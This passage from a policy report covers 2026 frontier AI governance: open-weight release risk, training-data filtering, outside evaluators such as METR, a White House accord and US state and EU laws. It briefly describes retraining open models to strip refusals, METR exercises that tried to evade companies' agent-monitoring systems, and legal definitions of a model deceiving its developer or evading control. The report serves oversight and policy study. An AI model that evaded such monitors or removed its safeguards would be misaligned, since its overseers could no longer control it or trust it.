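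Both camps have money at stake. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) observed that companies selling closed models gain from extra scrutiny of open ones. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, warned of rules that protect the largest firms from competition. On the other side, Nvidia sells the chips people need to run open models.

The case for withholding a model's weights is stronger for biological capabilities than for cyber ones. A town council can use an open model to search its own network for forgotten access keys and revoke them the same week, but it cannot do anything comparable about a new virus.

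### What a release adds

One way to settle particular cases is to ask about marginal risk, an idea that Sayash Kapoor and others applied to open models in 2024:

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes − expected harm if it does not

A model has a marginal risk near zero if it gives criminals only what they can already download, even if it looks alarming on its own. Thinking Machines used this reasoning for Inkling and Inkling-Small, the open models it released in 2026. It compared them with existing open models, had four outside organisations test Inkling, and concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk. It also sensibly considered whether the models might make an existing capability easier to use.

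Whether an open model adds new danger depends on which models it is compared with. The Decoder reported that British and American government testers jointly examined Kimi K3 and found it far behind the leading American models at offensive cyber tasks but ahead of GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 therefore added nothing to what closed models could already do, but it was the most capable open model so far at these tasks, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. The comparison with open models is the right one for a criminal whom closed models' safeguards keep out. Tse and colleagues recommend lighter checks for open models well below the closed frontier, but on cyber ability that rule could let through the most dangerous model an ordinary attacker can get.

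Small additions also accumulate. Suppose attackers do $100 million of damage a year with existing open models, and each new release raises that total by 5 per cent. Each release looks minor compared with the one before it, but after twenty releases the annual damage is about $265 million (1.05²⁰ × $100 million). Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically. Comparing each model with a baseline from a fixed date would track the trend more reliably.

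The test also makes the unilateralist's curse worse. Once one developer has published a dangerous model by mistake, the other four can truthfully say that releasing theirs would add little risk.

### Publishing later, and testing for the worst

Several proposals would let developers publish some models under conditions. The simplest is to delay publication and give defenders access first. Tse and colleagues offer GLM-5.3 as an example. After the trial with security partners, Z.ai opened the model more widely through an API, and it published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Its release statement is dated 14 August 2026, and by 24 September Hedlin listed GLM-5.3 among the capable open models. A company with a large security staff can repair a good deal in six weeks, but that is a short time for the volunteers who maintain open-source software, because they already had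 a backlog of reported flaws.

Thinking Machines suggests an extra stage in which outsiders can retrain a model for their own work on the developer's servers, where the developer can still watch for misuse and block accounts. The company says each step towards openness should depend on evidence, but it has not yet said how much evidence a step would need or what finding would stop one.

A developer also needs to know what the model can do once somebody removes its safeguards. Refusals barely slowed AISI's testers, so a developer learns very little from a test that ends when the model refuses. Thinking Machines trained versions of Inkling and Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, then measured their abilities in biology, chemistry and hacking. The retrained models still did no better than existing open models. This kind of test should be a minimum requirement for any open release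 of a frontier model. However, it cannot establish the worst case, because an attacker may have more time, better data or a technique that nobody has invented yet.

### Models that never learned the dangerous part

Training a finished model to refuse, or to "unlearn" what it knows, gives little protection once the weights are public. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report that a few hundred steps of retraining or fewer (a step is one round of adjustments to the weights) consistently undid the effects of such methods. The researchers instead tried removing dangerous material from the training data.

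Their filter first searched each training document for a list of suspicious terms. About one document in twelve contained at least two. In the fuller version of the filter, the team then used a small AI model to select which of those documents to leave out. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training. The team trained models from scratch with and without the filter, then tried to teach the missing biology to the models trained on filtered data. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and showed no loss of unrelated abilities.

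That is more than ten times the resistance of the earlier methods, but 300 million tokens is only about 0.05 per cent of the text the models were first trained on, and a determined group could retrain a model on more. The filtered models could also use dangerous information they were given, for instance through a search tool, and no defence the team tried withstood retraining combined with supplied information.

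Two newer approaches build on this. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filters the data and also repeatedly pushes the model away from the unwanted knowledge while it learns everything else. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to direct what a model learns about each dangerous subject into a separate module that the developer can remove. A company could then publish the model without its virology module and keep the complete version for vetted laboratories. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a similar design, with one version for the public and another for authorised users.

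| Method | Largest model tested | Resistance to retraining | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering (O'Brien and colleagues) | 6.9 billion weights | Up to 10,000 steps | The model can use dangerous information supplied to it |
| Filtering plus suppression (Glarou and Jaggi) | 1 billion weights | Over 20 times as much text needed as after filtering alone | Ordinary medical text stood in for dangerous knowledge |
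| Removable modules (Roland and colleagues) | 5 billion weights | About the same as filtering | An attacker with more resources would probably recover part of the knowledge |

These are the most encouraging results for open models so far, and Roland and colleagues found that removal became more effective as their models grew. But Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, is nearly 60 times larger than the largest model in the table, and a frontier model may be able to work out some of what its developer left out. The method also suits biology better than hacking. Thinking Machines notes that much dangerous biology depends on particular experimental findings, which a developer can delete. Hacking draws largely on ordinary programming, and a company would struggle to sell a model that does not understand code. Roland and colleagues included cybersecurity, but they measured how well their models predicted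 research papers on the subject, not whether the models could break into computer systems.

### Waiting until society is ready

If a developer cannot make the model safe enough, it can wait until the world is better prepared. Seger and colleagues expected some models to become safe to release openly as society's defences improved. Tse and colleagues include this in the release decision by weighing what the model can do, who could use it and where, against society's capacity to withstand the harm. The same weights might therefore be too dangerous to publish this year but acceptable in two years.

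This is the only proposal that directly addresses the exposed period, but neither Z.ai nor Thinking Machines has said how to measure readiness, and both currently judge it for themselves. Readiness also varies between countries, while anyone anywhere can download the weights. A release that Japan could cope with might overwhelm a poorer country with no cyber agency.

A developer could make the condition concrete, for example by naming twenty widely used programs, letting their maintainers use the model first, and publishing the weights only when users had installed patches for nine-tenths of the serious flaws the model found. Open-source software would have fallen far short of that standard in November 2026, when most of the flaws Anthropic had reported still had no known patch. While the developer waited, a competitor without such a condition could publish an equally capable model.

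## Testing and audit by outsiders

Thinking Machines had four outside organisations test Inkling before publishing the weights, but the company itself decided whether the results were good enough. Other frontier developers work with outsiders in much the same way. Some outsiders test a model, while others audit the company's controls, which requires a different kind of access.

### How the two examinations work

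Suppose a company lets an AI agent write software unattended and relies on an automated monitor to catch the agent if it starts attacking other computers. Testing the model would measure how good the agent is at such attacks, but not whether the company would stop them. An auditor could check that by examining the monitor and the staff who respond to its alerts. The auditor might plant 100 attacks and find that the monitor flags 95, then discover that staff read the alerts only on weekdays. If attacks come evenly through the week and must be stopped the same day, staff will stop about 68 in 100 (95 × 5/7).

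Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, the non-profit evaluator METR tested how well the model could do AI research, and it described the work in September 2026 (METR, 2026). METR gave the model a small number of tasks, such as investigating an open-ended question and writing a report, but took most of its evidence from Anthropic. The company supplied scores on 212 benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), answered a questionnaire and let METR interview one employee.

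METR has also tried to defeat the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. METR's *Updates* describes a three-week exercise at Anthropic, published in March, and another at OpenAI, published in October. An employee of Redwood Research, a separate AI safety organisation, took part in the OpenAI exercise. Both exercises uncovered new weaknesses, but they were narrower than a full audit because they focused on monitoring.

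| Step | Testing a model (Claude Mythos 5.1) | Testing a company's controls (OpenAI's agent monitoring) |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The model through an API, with its reasoning visible, plus Anthropic's own data | The internal monitoring system |
| Question | How well can the model do AI research? | Can a misbehaving agent evade the monitoring? |
| Time | 10 business days | Three weeks |
| Findings | A summary that METR drafted, Anthropic could edit and METR then approved | A public account that reports several new weaknesses |
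| Who can act on them | Anthropic | OpenAI |

Ten days is a short time to find rare faults. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 tasks, and testers give it 300. They have a 97 per cent chance (0.9999³⁰⁰) of seeing nothing wrong. If customers give the model a million tasks a day, the fault will appear about 100 times a day. An audit can partly make up for this by checking whether the company would notice those cases and what it would do about them.

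Outsiders can also check a company's reasoning. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report discussed the danger of AI automating AI research, and relied partly on a survey of how staff used the company's models. In May METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the survey's sample size, questions and framing, and said earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. The report also relied on internal tests that Anthropic had not published. METR had seen some of that evidence but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

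### Washington asks to go first

In all these cases, only the company could act on the findings. The US government came closer to controlling a release in June 2026. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security. AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), an entry in a database of AI laws, lists a cybersecurity clearinghouse and classified benchmarks for AI models among the order's measures. An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot by itself require a private company to hand over a model for testing.

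On 24 June OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government had asked the company to release GPT-5.6 first to a short list of trusted partners. Officials would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, reports that the request came out of conversations with the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy. Stan calls it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

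Both offices advise the president and neither can license or ban software, so in principle OpenAI could have refused. But 12 days earlier, the Commerce Department had used export controls against Anthropic's newest models, and Anthropic had cut off every customer to comply. OpenAI's managers therefore had evidence that the government could use its legal powers to block a model.

Approving customers one by one gives officials influence at the best time, before the model is widely available. But because the arrangement rested on a request, no statute set criteria for approval, a deadline or a right of appeal. OpenAI was answering to the government, but a customer the government turned away, such as a firm that writes software for hospitals, would have had no legal right to an explanation.

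In August, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models. CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House had still not published the framework. A day earlier, in *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition of AI policy advocates had urged Trump to publish it. They objected to a confidential process that gives the federal government priority access to frontier models.

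Officials have good reasons to keep some of the tests secret. A developer that knows the questions can train its model to pass, and attackers might learn something from a detailed hacking exercise. Those reasons do not justify secrecy about which models a company should submit, how long officials may take and what happens if a model does badly. Unless those rules are public, outsiders cannot tell whether companies and officials have kept to the framework.

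### The dispute over British testing

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the same day. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relays a Politico report that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep the new models from another tester, Britain's AISI, until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". This too was a request, and neither company answered Kelly's questions about it before publication.

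A government might reasonably want to be the first to learn of a capability that threatens its own networks. Giving it a few days' priority would do little harm if other testers still got their turn before release. But according to the reports, the models went on sale without AISI having tested them. METR, a private organisation, published its own pre-release evaluation of Opus 5.5 on launch day, so it had been able to examine a model that an allied government reportedly had not.

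AISI had produced some of the best public evidence on Mythos Preview in April. Attackers can use a new model against British hospitals as soon as they can use it against American ones. After a launch, AISI can presumably get access as a customer, but it could then test the model only with its safeguards on, and too late to affect the release decision.

The administration soon changed its mind. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that American developers could again give AISI early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the request nor its reversal required a change in the law, so the administration could make a similar request again. AISI depends on the goodwill of the companies and the US government for access to American models before release.

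### The White House Accord

On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft have published safety policies for frontier AI but are not among the six. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the agreement as voluntary. It has four parts:

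- The company sets internal controls on its models.
- An internal team monitors risks and deals with those it finds.
- Outside auditors or evaluators assess whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the findings and the company's response.

If an auditor finds that a safeguard does not work, the internal team has to deal with it and the board committee reviews what the team did. This is stronger than a safety framework that no outsider examines, because directors will at least see when managers ignore a problem. But the company still decides whether to restrict the release, and no outsider can overrule it.

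The accord set no dates, but the government's AI task force agreed some with the companies in early December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it aims to convene the board committee to review compliance.

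The companies are therefore hiring auditors up to a month before the standards those auditors would check have to exist. Each company's standards are also internal, so a company with modest ones could pass more easily than a company with demanding ones. And no deadline applies to the audits themselves. (An Illinois law will require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028.)

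### Who counts as independent

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to be an independent assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could therefore keep its promise either by hiring a firm for two weeks to confirm that its filters are switched on or by opening its internal data to specialists for three months. Desai also warns that an assessor may have helped to design the controls it is judging, and that readers of a favourable report may not notice that it left out the main risks.

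Desai wants assessors to meet minimum qualifications, publish their methods, disclose commercial ties and have the quality of their work independently checked, with accreditation where appropriate. Desai's company, Schellman, sells accredited AI assessments and would probably gain business from such rules. The accord does have the gap Desai identifies, but the proposed remedy deserves more scrutiny. Requiring accreditation could favour established audit firms over small research groups that know more about how frontier models behave.

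Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) offers a partial definition of independence: evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic works with METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. However, a rule about money addresses only some of the pressures that every kind of evaluator can face.

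| Evaluator | Who pays | Where pressure could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial audit firm | Usually the developer | The developer can hire a different firm next time |
| METR | Donors, while developers provide free use of their models | The developer can end its access |
| Government institute | Taxpayers | The developer can refuse access, and politicians can intervene |

METR is in a better position than the paid auditor in one respect, because it takes no fees from the companies. In August it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. However, METR promoted responsible scaling policies as a promising idea in 2023, and it now reviews how Anthropic carries one out. This tie is much weaker than designing the company's controls, but a strict rule would require METR to disclose it.

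### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is METR's most thorough examination of a company so far. It assesses how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, which determines how quickly new capabilities arrive and so how long society has to prepare for each. The assessment was relevant to one of Anthropic's controls, because the company's policy sets a threshold for accelerated research, but it was not a test of one model or an ordinary audit of controls.

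Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. But they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). In mid-October, Anthropic began giving six METR employees company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

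METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement came from an index that combines many benchmark scores.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same data under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
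| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

At 1.9 times the old pace, twelve months bring almost 23 months of progress at the old pace. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If that is right and Anthropic's pace has doubled, its pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It was much less sure about real work that has no clear right answer, because most of the evidence came from tasks that have one.

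Deeper access made the biggest difference when METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's Risk Report. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that exceeding two overall "seems plausible". METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97.

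The public wording was defensible, but it did not show readers how close the decision had been. This mattered because Anthropic's threshold covers models that have plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Nobody could have reached that judgement with much confidence from the public report alone.

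### What readers could not check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's account, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions, say that its account had been redacted, and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

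Anthropic has a respectable reason for withholding details of how it sped up its research. Rivals who learned them might do the same, which would leave everyone else even less time to prepare. But withholding the details also protects the company's commercial lead, and readers who cannot see the evidence cannot tell which purpose a particular cut served.

The missing evidence matters more because it is ambiguous. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both unsure how to combine them. Readers know that the benchmark data allow any answer between 1.1 and 2.9, and that METR settled near 2 after seeing more evidence, but they cannot check whether they would have reached the same figure. Most people will not see the range. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*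 (2026) opened by saying that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago, without mentioning that the estimate applied only to well-specified tasks.

Six weeks earlier, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra had set a higher standard in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra (2026) argues that companies' safety claims are still too vague for anyone to verify, so evaluators should produce evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Other companies could then copy good safety methods, scientists with no stake in faster development could form their own views, and outsiders could spot an evaluator who was incompetent or too friendly. The November assessment served the last purpose poorly, because readers can judge how candid METR was about what is missing but not how it handled the most important evidence.

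Some evidence will have to stay private, and each additional group that holds it gives thieves another target. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. A second team of evaluators could examine the same private evidence without consulting the first. If both teams arrived at a factor of about two, the public would have more reason to believe the figure, even without seeing the data.

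### Accountability without a veto

In September Amodei compared evaluators embedded in AI companies to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that the comparison does not fit METR, because bank supervisors work for the government and have legal authority, whereas Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Gyges adds that METR has only about 35 employees, accepts free use of models that would otherwise be expensive, and has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's recent funding to a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. The programme got its money from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that the money would go to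 METR, but concedes that this is unproven.

The objection about withdrawal is the most serious, because more staff and stricter conflict-of-interest rules would not resolve it. METR itself said in an older statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything or provided meaningful oversight or accountability.

Some evidence suggests that METR can criticise a company and keep its access. METR publicly rejected the reasoning in Anthropic's February report, and three months later Anthropic gave it access for a much longer examination. But this is only one company, which was calling for outside scrutiny at the time, so it is weak evidence of how a developer would behave if an evaluator's findings threatened a major launch. OpenAI's dismissals in October may also have made employees more cautious about talking to evaluators.

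By Bovens's definition, a forum does not need a veto, because a damaged reputation is also a consequence. Publicity may have had an effect in November. Five days after METR wrote that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the threshold in July, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, which put its conditional promises to delay into effect. Anthropic cited future models as its reason, so the timing does not prove that METR caused the announcement. Still, a public finding makes it harder for managers to keep saying that a threshold is some way off.

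Customers can also put financial pressure on developers. Desai argues that executives who choose AI suppliers need to know who assessed a product, which safeguards they examined and what they left out. A large bank that reads a negative report may buy from another developer, but comparing developers is difficult if one auditor examined everything and another examined only two filters.

In the invented example used earlier to compare private and public costs, the company expected to gain $1 billion from a dangerous release and to bear $100 million of the expected harm. A critical report would change its decision only if the company expected it to cost more than $900 million in lost business. Customers look after their own interests first. A bank has good reason to ask whether a model will leak its data, but much less reason to ask whether criminals will use it against a hospital. Pressure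 from customers should therefore work better against accidental misuse and faulty behaviour than against deliberate attacks on other people.

The public also often learns of an evaluator's findings late. METR published its evaluation of Opus 5.5 on the day Anthropic released the model. Public criticism can still change how a company runs a hosted model after release, but for open weights it would come too late. If the company had to publish the findings some weeks before release, customers, reporters and officials could respond before it made its final decision, so an evaluator without a veto could do more. The White House has considered giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, but the December deadlines do not require companies to wait between publication and release.

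## Laws on disclosure, incident reports and permission to release

Companies joined the White House Accord voluntarily, but three states have made some similar commitments mandatory. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow in January 2027. Each requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and Illinois will also require a yearly outside audit. The European Union can make a company withdraw a model it is already selling. None of these laws requires a developer to get permission before release, which would be the most demanding kind of law.

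### What the state laws cover

Three state laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations: the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act before it took effect, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Their main duties fall on "large" developers, those that, together with affiliated companies, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls the result a de facto national standard, because developers offer the same models across the country.

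| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but framework and audit from January 2028 |
| Large developers must publish | Framework, and a risk summary for each release | The same | The same |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
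| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Not in this Act | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York |
| Power to refuse a release as unsafe | None | None | None |

The laws cover only catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An incident counts only if it involves the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

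Much of the harm that worries hospitals and town councils falls outside this definition. A thousand break-ins costing $2 million each do $2 billion of damage, but each one is far below the threshold. The attackers of autumn 2026 also chose their own targets, so a court might decide that they had supervised the AI. The laws do not address accidental misuse at all, such as a patient taking the wrong dose on a chatbot's advice.

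In one respect the definition is stricter than the companies' own rules. A developer may ignore dangerous information that people can easily find elsewhere, but not if the only other easy source is another AI model. Meta's framework, by contrast, counts only harm that Meta's model would uniquely make possible.

### Publishing a framework

A large developer must explain in its framework how it sets its danger thresholds, chooses safeguards, uses outside evaluators, protects its weights and reviews all this before a release. The laws set no minimum for any of these. New York's law requires slightly more than the others, because a company must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject.

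The company must follow its published framework, and each state's attorney general can seek a fine if it does not. This makes voluntary promises enforceable, but it also gives managers a reason to promise less. A promise to withhold a model until outside testers fail to break its safeguards carries legal risk, while a promise to "consider" the testers' views carries almost none. If the company changes its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and explain why. It could therefore relax a rule on Monday, release a model on Tuesday and publish the change four weeks later, as long as it said nothing misleading in the meantime.

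For each release, a large developer must also summarise its risk assessments, their results and how far outsiders were involved. It can publish the summary on the day of the release, which gives nobody time to prepare. In the earlier hospital example, a summary on the day of release leaves the hospitals exposed for 120 days. If the law required the summary 30 days earlier and the hospitals acted on it at once, they would be exposed for 90. (They would need more than a summary to know what to repair.)

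Smaller developers have much lighter duties. A start-up with $100 million in revenue could publish the weights of a frontier model with little more than a contact address, a release date and a list of languages, intended uses and restrictions. It would still have to report incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. The revenue threshold reduces paperwork for small firms, but their downloadable models can do as much damage as those from large firms.

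### Reporting incidents and protecting staff

Four kinds of event count as a critical safety incident: harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, tampering with or theft of model weights that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Only the last must be reported even if nobody has been hurt. If criminals stole a frontier model's weights, none of the three laws would require a report of the theft until it led to a death or injury.

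The reporting deadlines also start at different points. In California, a company has 15 days from when it discovers the incident. In New York and Illinois, it has 72 hours from when it has good reason to believe an incident has happened, so it cannot wait for a full investigation before reporting. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by Pozza, Scott and White, lists the shorter deadline among the marked differences between New York's law and California's.

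Incident reports go to state officials and are exempt from public records requests. Officials may pass them to other parts of government. The public gets yearly summaries without company names, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Secrecy makes sense until a weakness is fixed, but a hospital will learn of a threat in time only if an official decides to warn it.

California and Illinois also protect employees who handle the risk of such incidents. A company may not punish them for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague with power to investigate. In California, an employee who sues need only show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. New York's Act has no such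 protection, so employees there must rely on general employment law.

SB 53's new whistleblower section does not protect disclosures to private evaluators. The dispute over OpenAI's dismissals in October was partly about how an employee had communicated with METR, one such evaluator. Companies increasingly rely on outside evaluators, and legislators could easily close this gap.

### The Illinois audit

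California's legislators dropped a plan for independent audits while drafting SB 53. Illinois adopted one despite strong opposition from the Trump administration, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from self-reporting by companies to independent verification.

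From 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must employ or hire people who understand frontier model safety, and must get access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. The developer can require the auditor to read those documents on its premises and can forbid notes. The auditor's report must describe any significant breach, assess the developer's internal controls and disclose conflicts of interest. The developer must publish a redacted copy and a summary within 30 days.

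These rules address part of Desai's complaint that the White House Accord never defined independence. But the auditor checks whether the company has followed the law and its own framework, so a company that carefully follows a weak framework could pass. The audit can also come long after the decisions it examines, because the law does not require a company to wait for it before releasing anything. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Opus 5.5 in September, so an auditor who reported in December would have judged both releases in hindsight.

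### Can a state stop a release?

No state can use these laws to block the release of a model because it is dangerous. New York and Illinois come closest by forbidding large developers to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. But the statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts, not the model's safety. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

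California and New York both considered banning the release of some models. California's SB 1047, which Goodwin (2025) describes as a stricter version of SB 53, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. According to MultiState, New York's bill of June 2025 contained a similar ban, but developers would have judged their own models. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and the final text has no ban.

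The remaining penalty is a fine, and $1 million is at most 0.2 per cent of the yearly revenue of any company in the "large" group. Even a $3 million fine that was certain to be imposed would not deter the company in the earlier invented example, which expected a net gain of $900 million from a dangerous release. The laws are more likely to work by producing evidence that customers, journalists and courts can use. New York may also require more of developers over time, because its new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further reporting rules and charge developers for its running costs.

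### The European Union's power to withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, whatever the company's revenue. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. Article 55 requires the company to test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; to assess and reduce the systemic risks; to report serious incidents without undue delay; and to protect the model against theft. These duties began in August 2025, though companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market.

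A code of practice published in July 2025 details how companies can comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies may sign it or show compliance in another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter, a company decides in advance how much risk it will accept. It then sends a report justifying each release to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Independent evaluators should normally help assess the model. A company has five days to report a serious security breach, such as the theft of model weights, even if nobody has been hurt.

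The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026 under the Act's timetable. It can demand documents, test a model and require the company to reduce a risk. Article 93 also allows it to have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It can fine a company that refuses up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine is €1.5 billion, enough to change the calculation in the invented example.

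In November 2025, the Commission proposed amendments, known as the digital omnibus, that mainly concerned delaying separate rules for high-risk uses such as hiring. It did not propose postponing the August 2026 date for general-purpose models.

The AI Office therefore has real power over a hosted model, but a company does not need its approval before release. If the company sends its report on the day the model goes on sale, the exposed period may already have begun by the time officials start reading. A recall of open weights could stop further official downloads but would not reach the copies people already have.

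### The licensing proposal of 2023

The idea of requiring permission for frontier AI became prominent in 2023. In May, Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licences. In July, *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Markus Anderljung and colleagues from universities, research institutes and AI companies, described how such a system could work.

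Their plan had three parts. Experts and officials would develop safety standards, and companies would register and report on their work so that regulators could anticipate new developments. Governments would then enforce the standards by penalising companies that broke them or by requiring a licence to deploy, and perhaps to train, a frontier model. The first standards might include outside scrutiny, a thorough risk assessment before release, and monitoring afterwards.

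A licensing requirement matters most when nobody knows how dangerous a model is. In August 2026, after a few days of test results, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached OpenAI's Critical level for hacking. If a company in that position needed a licence, it would have to delay the release because it could not yet show that its model met the standard. If officials had to prove that the model was dangerous, the company could release it. Much of the disagreement over the federal proposals is about whether a release should go ahead when the evidence is unclear.

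### What Congress has considered

By mid-September 2026, senators had proposed several AI bills but had no timetable for voting on them. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists Kennedy's kill switch bill, a proposal by Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence and a safety bill from Josh Hawley. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their bill.

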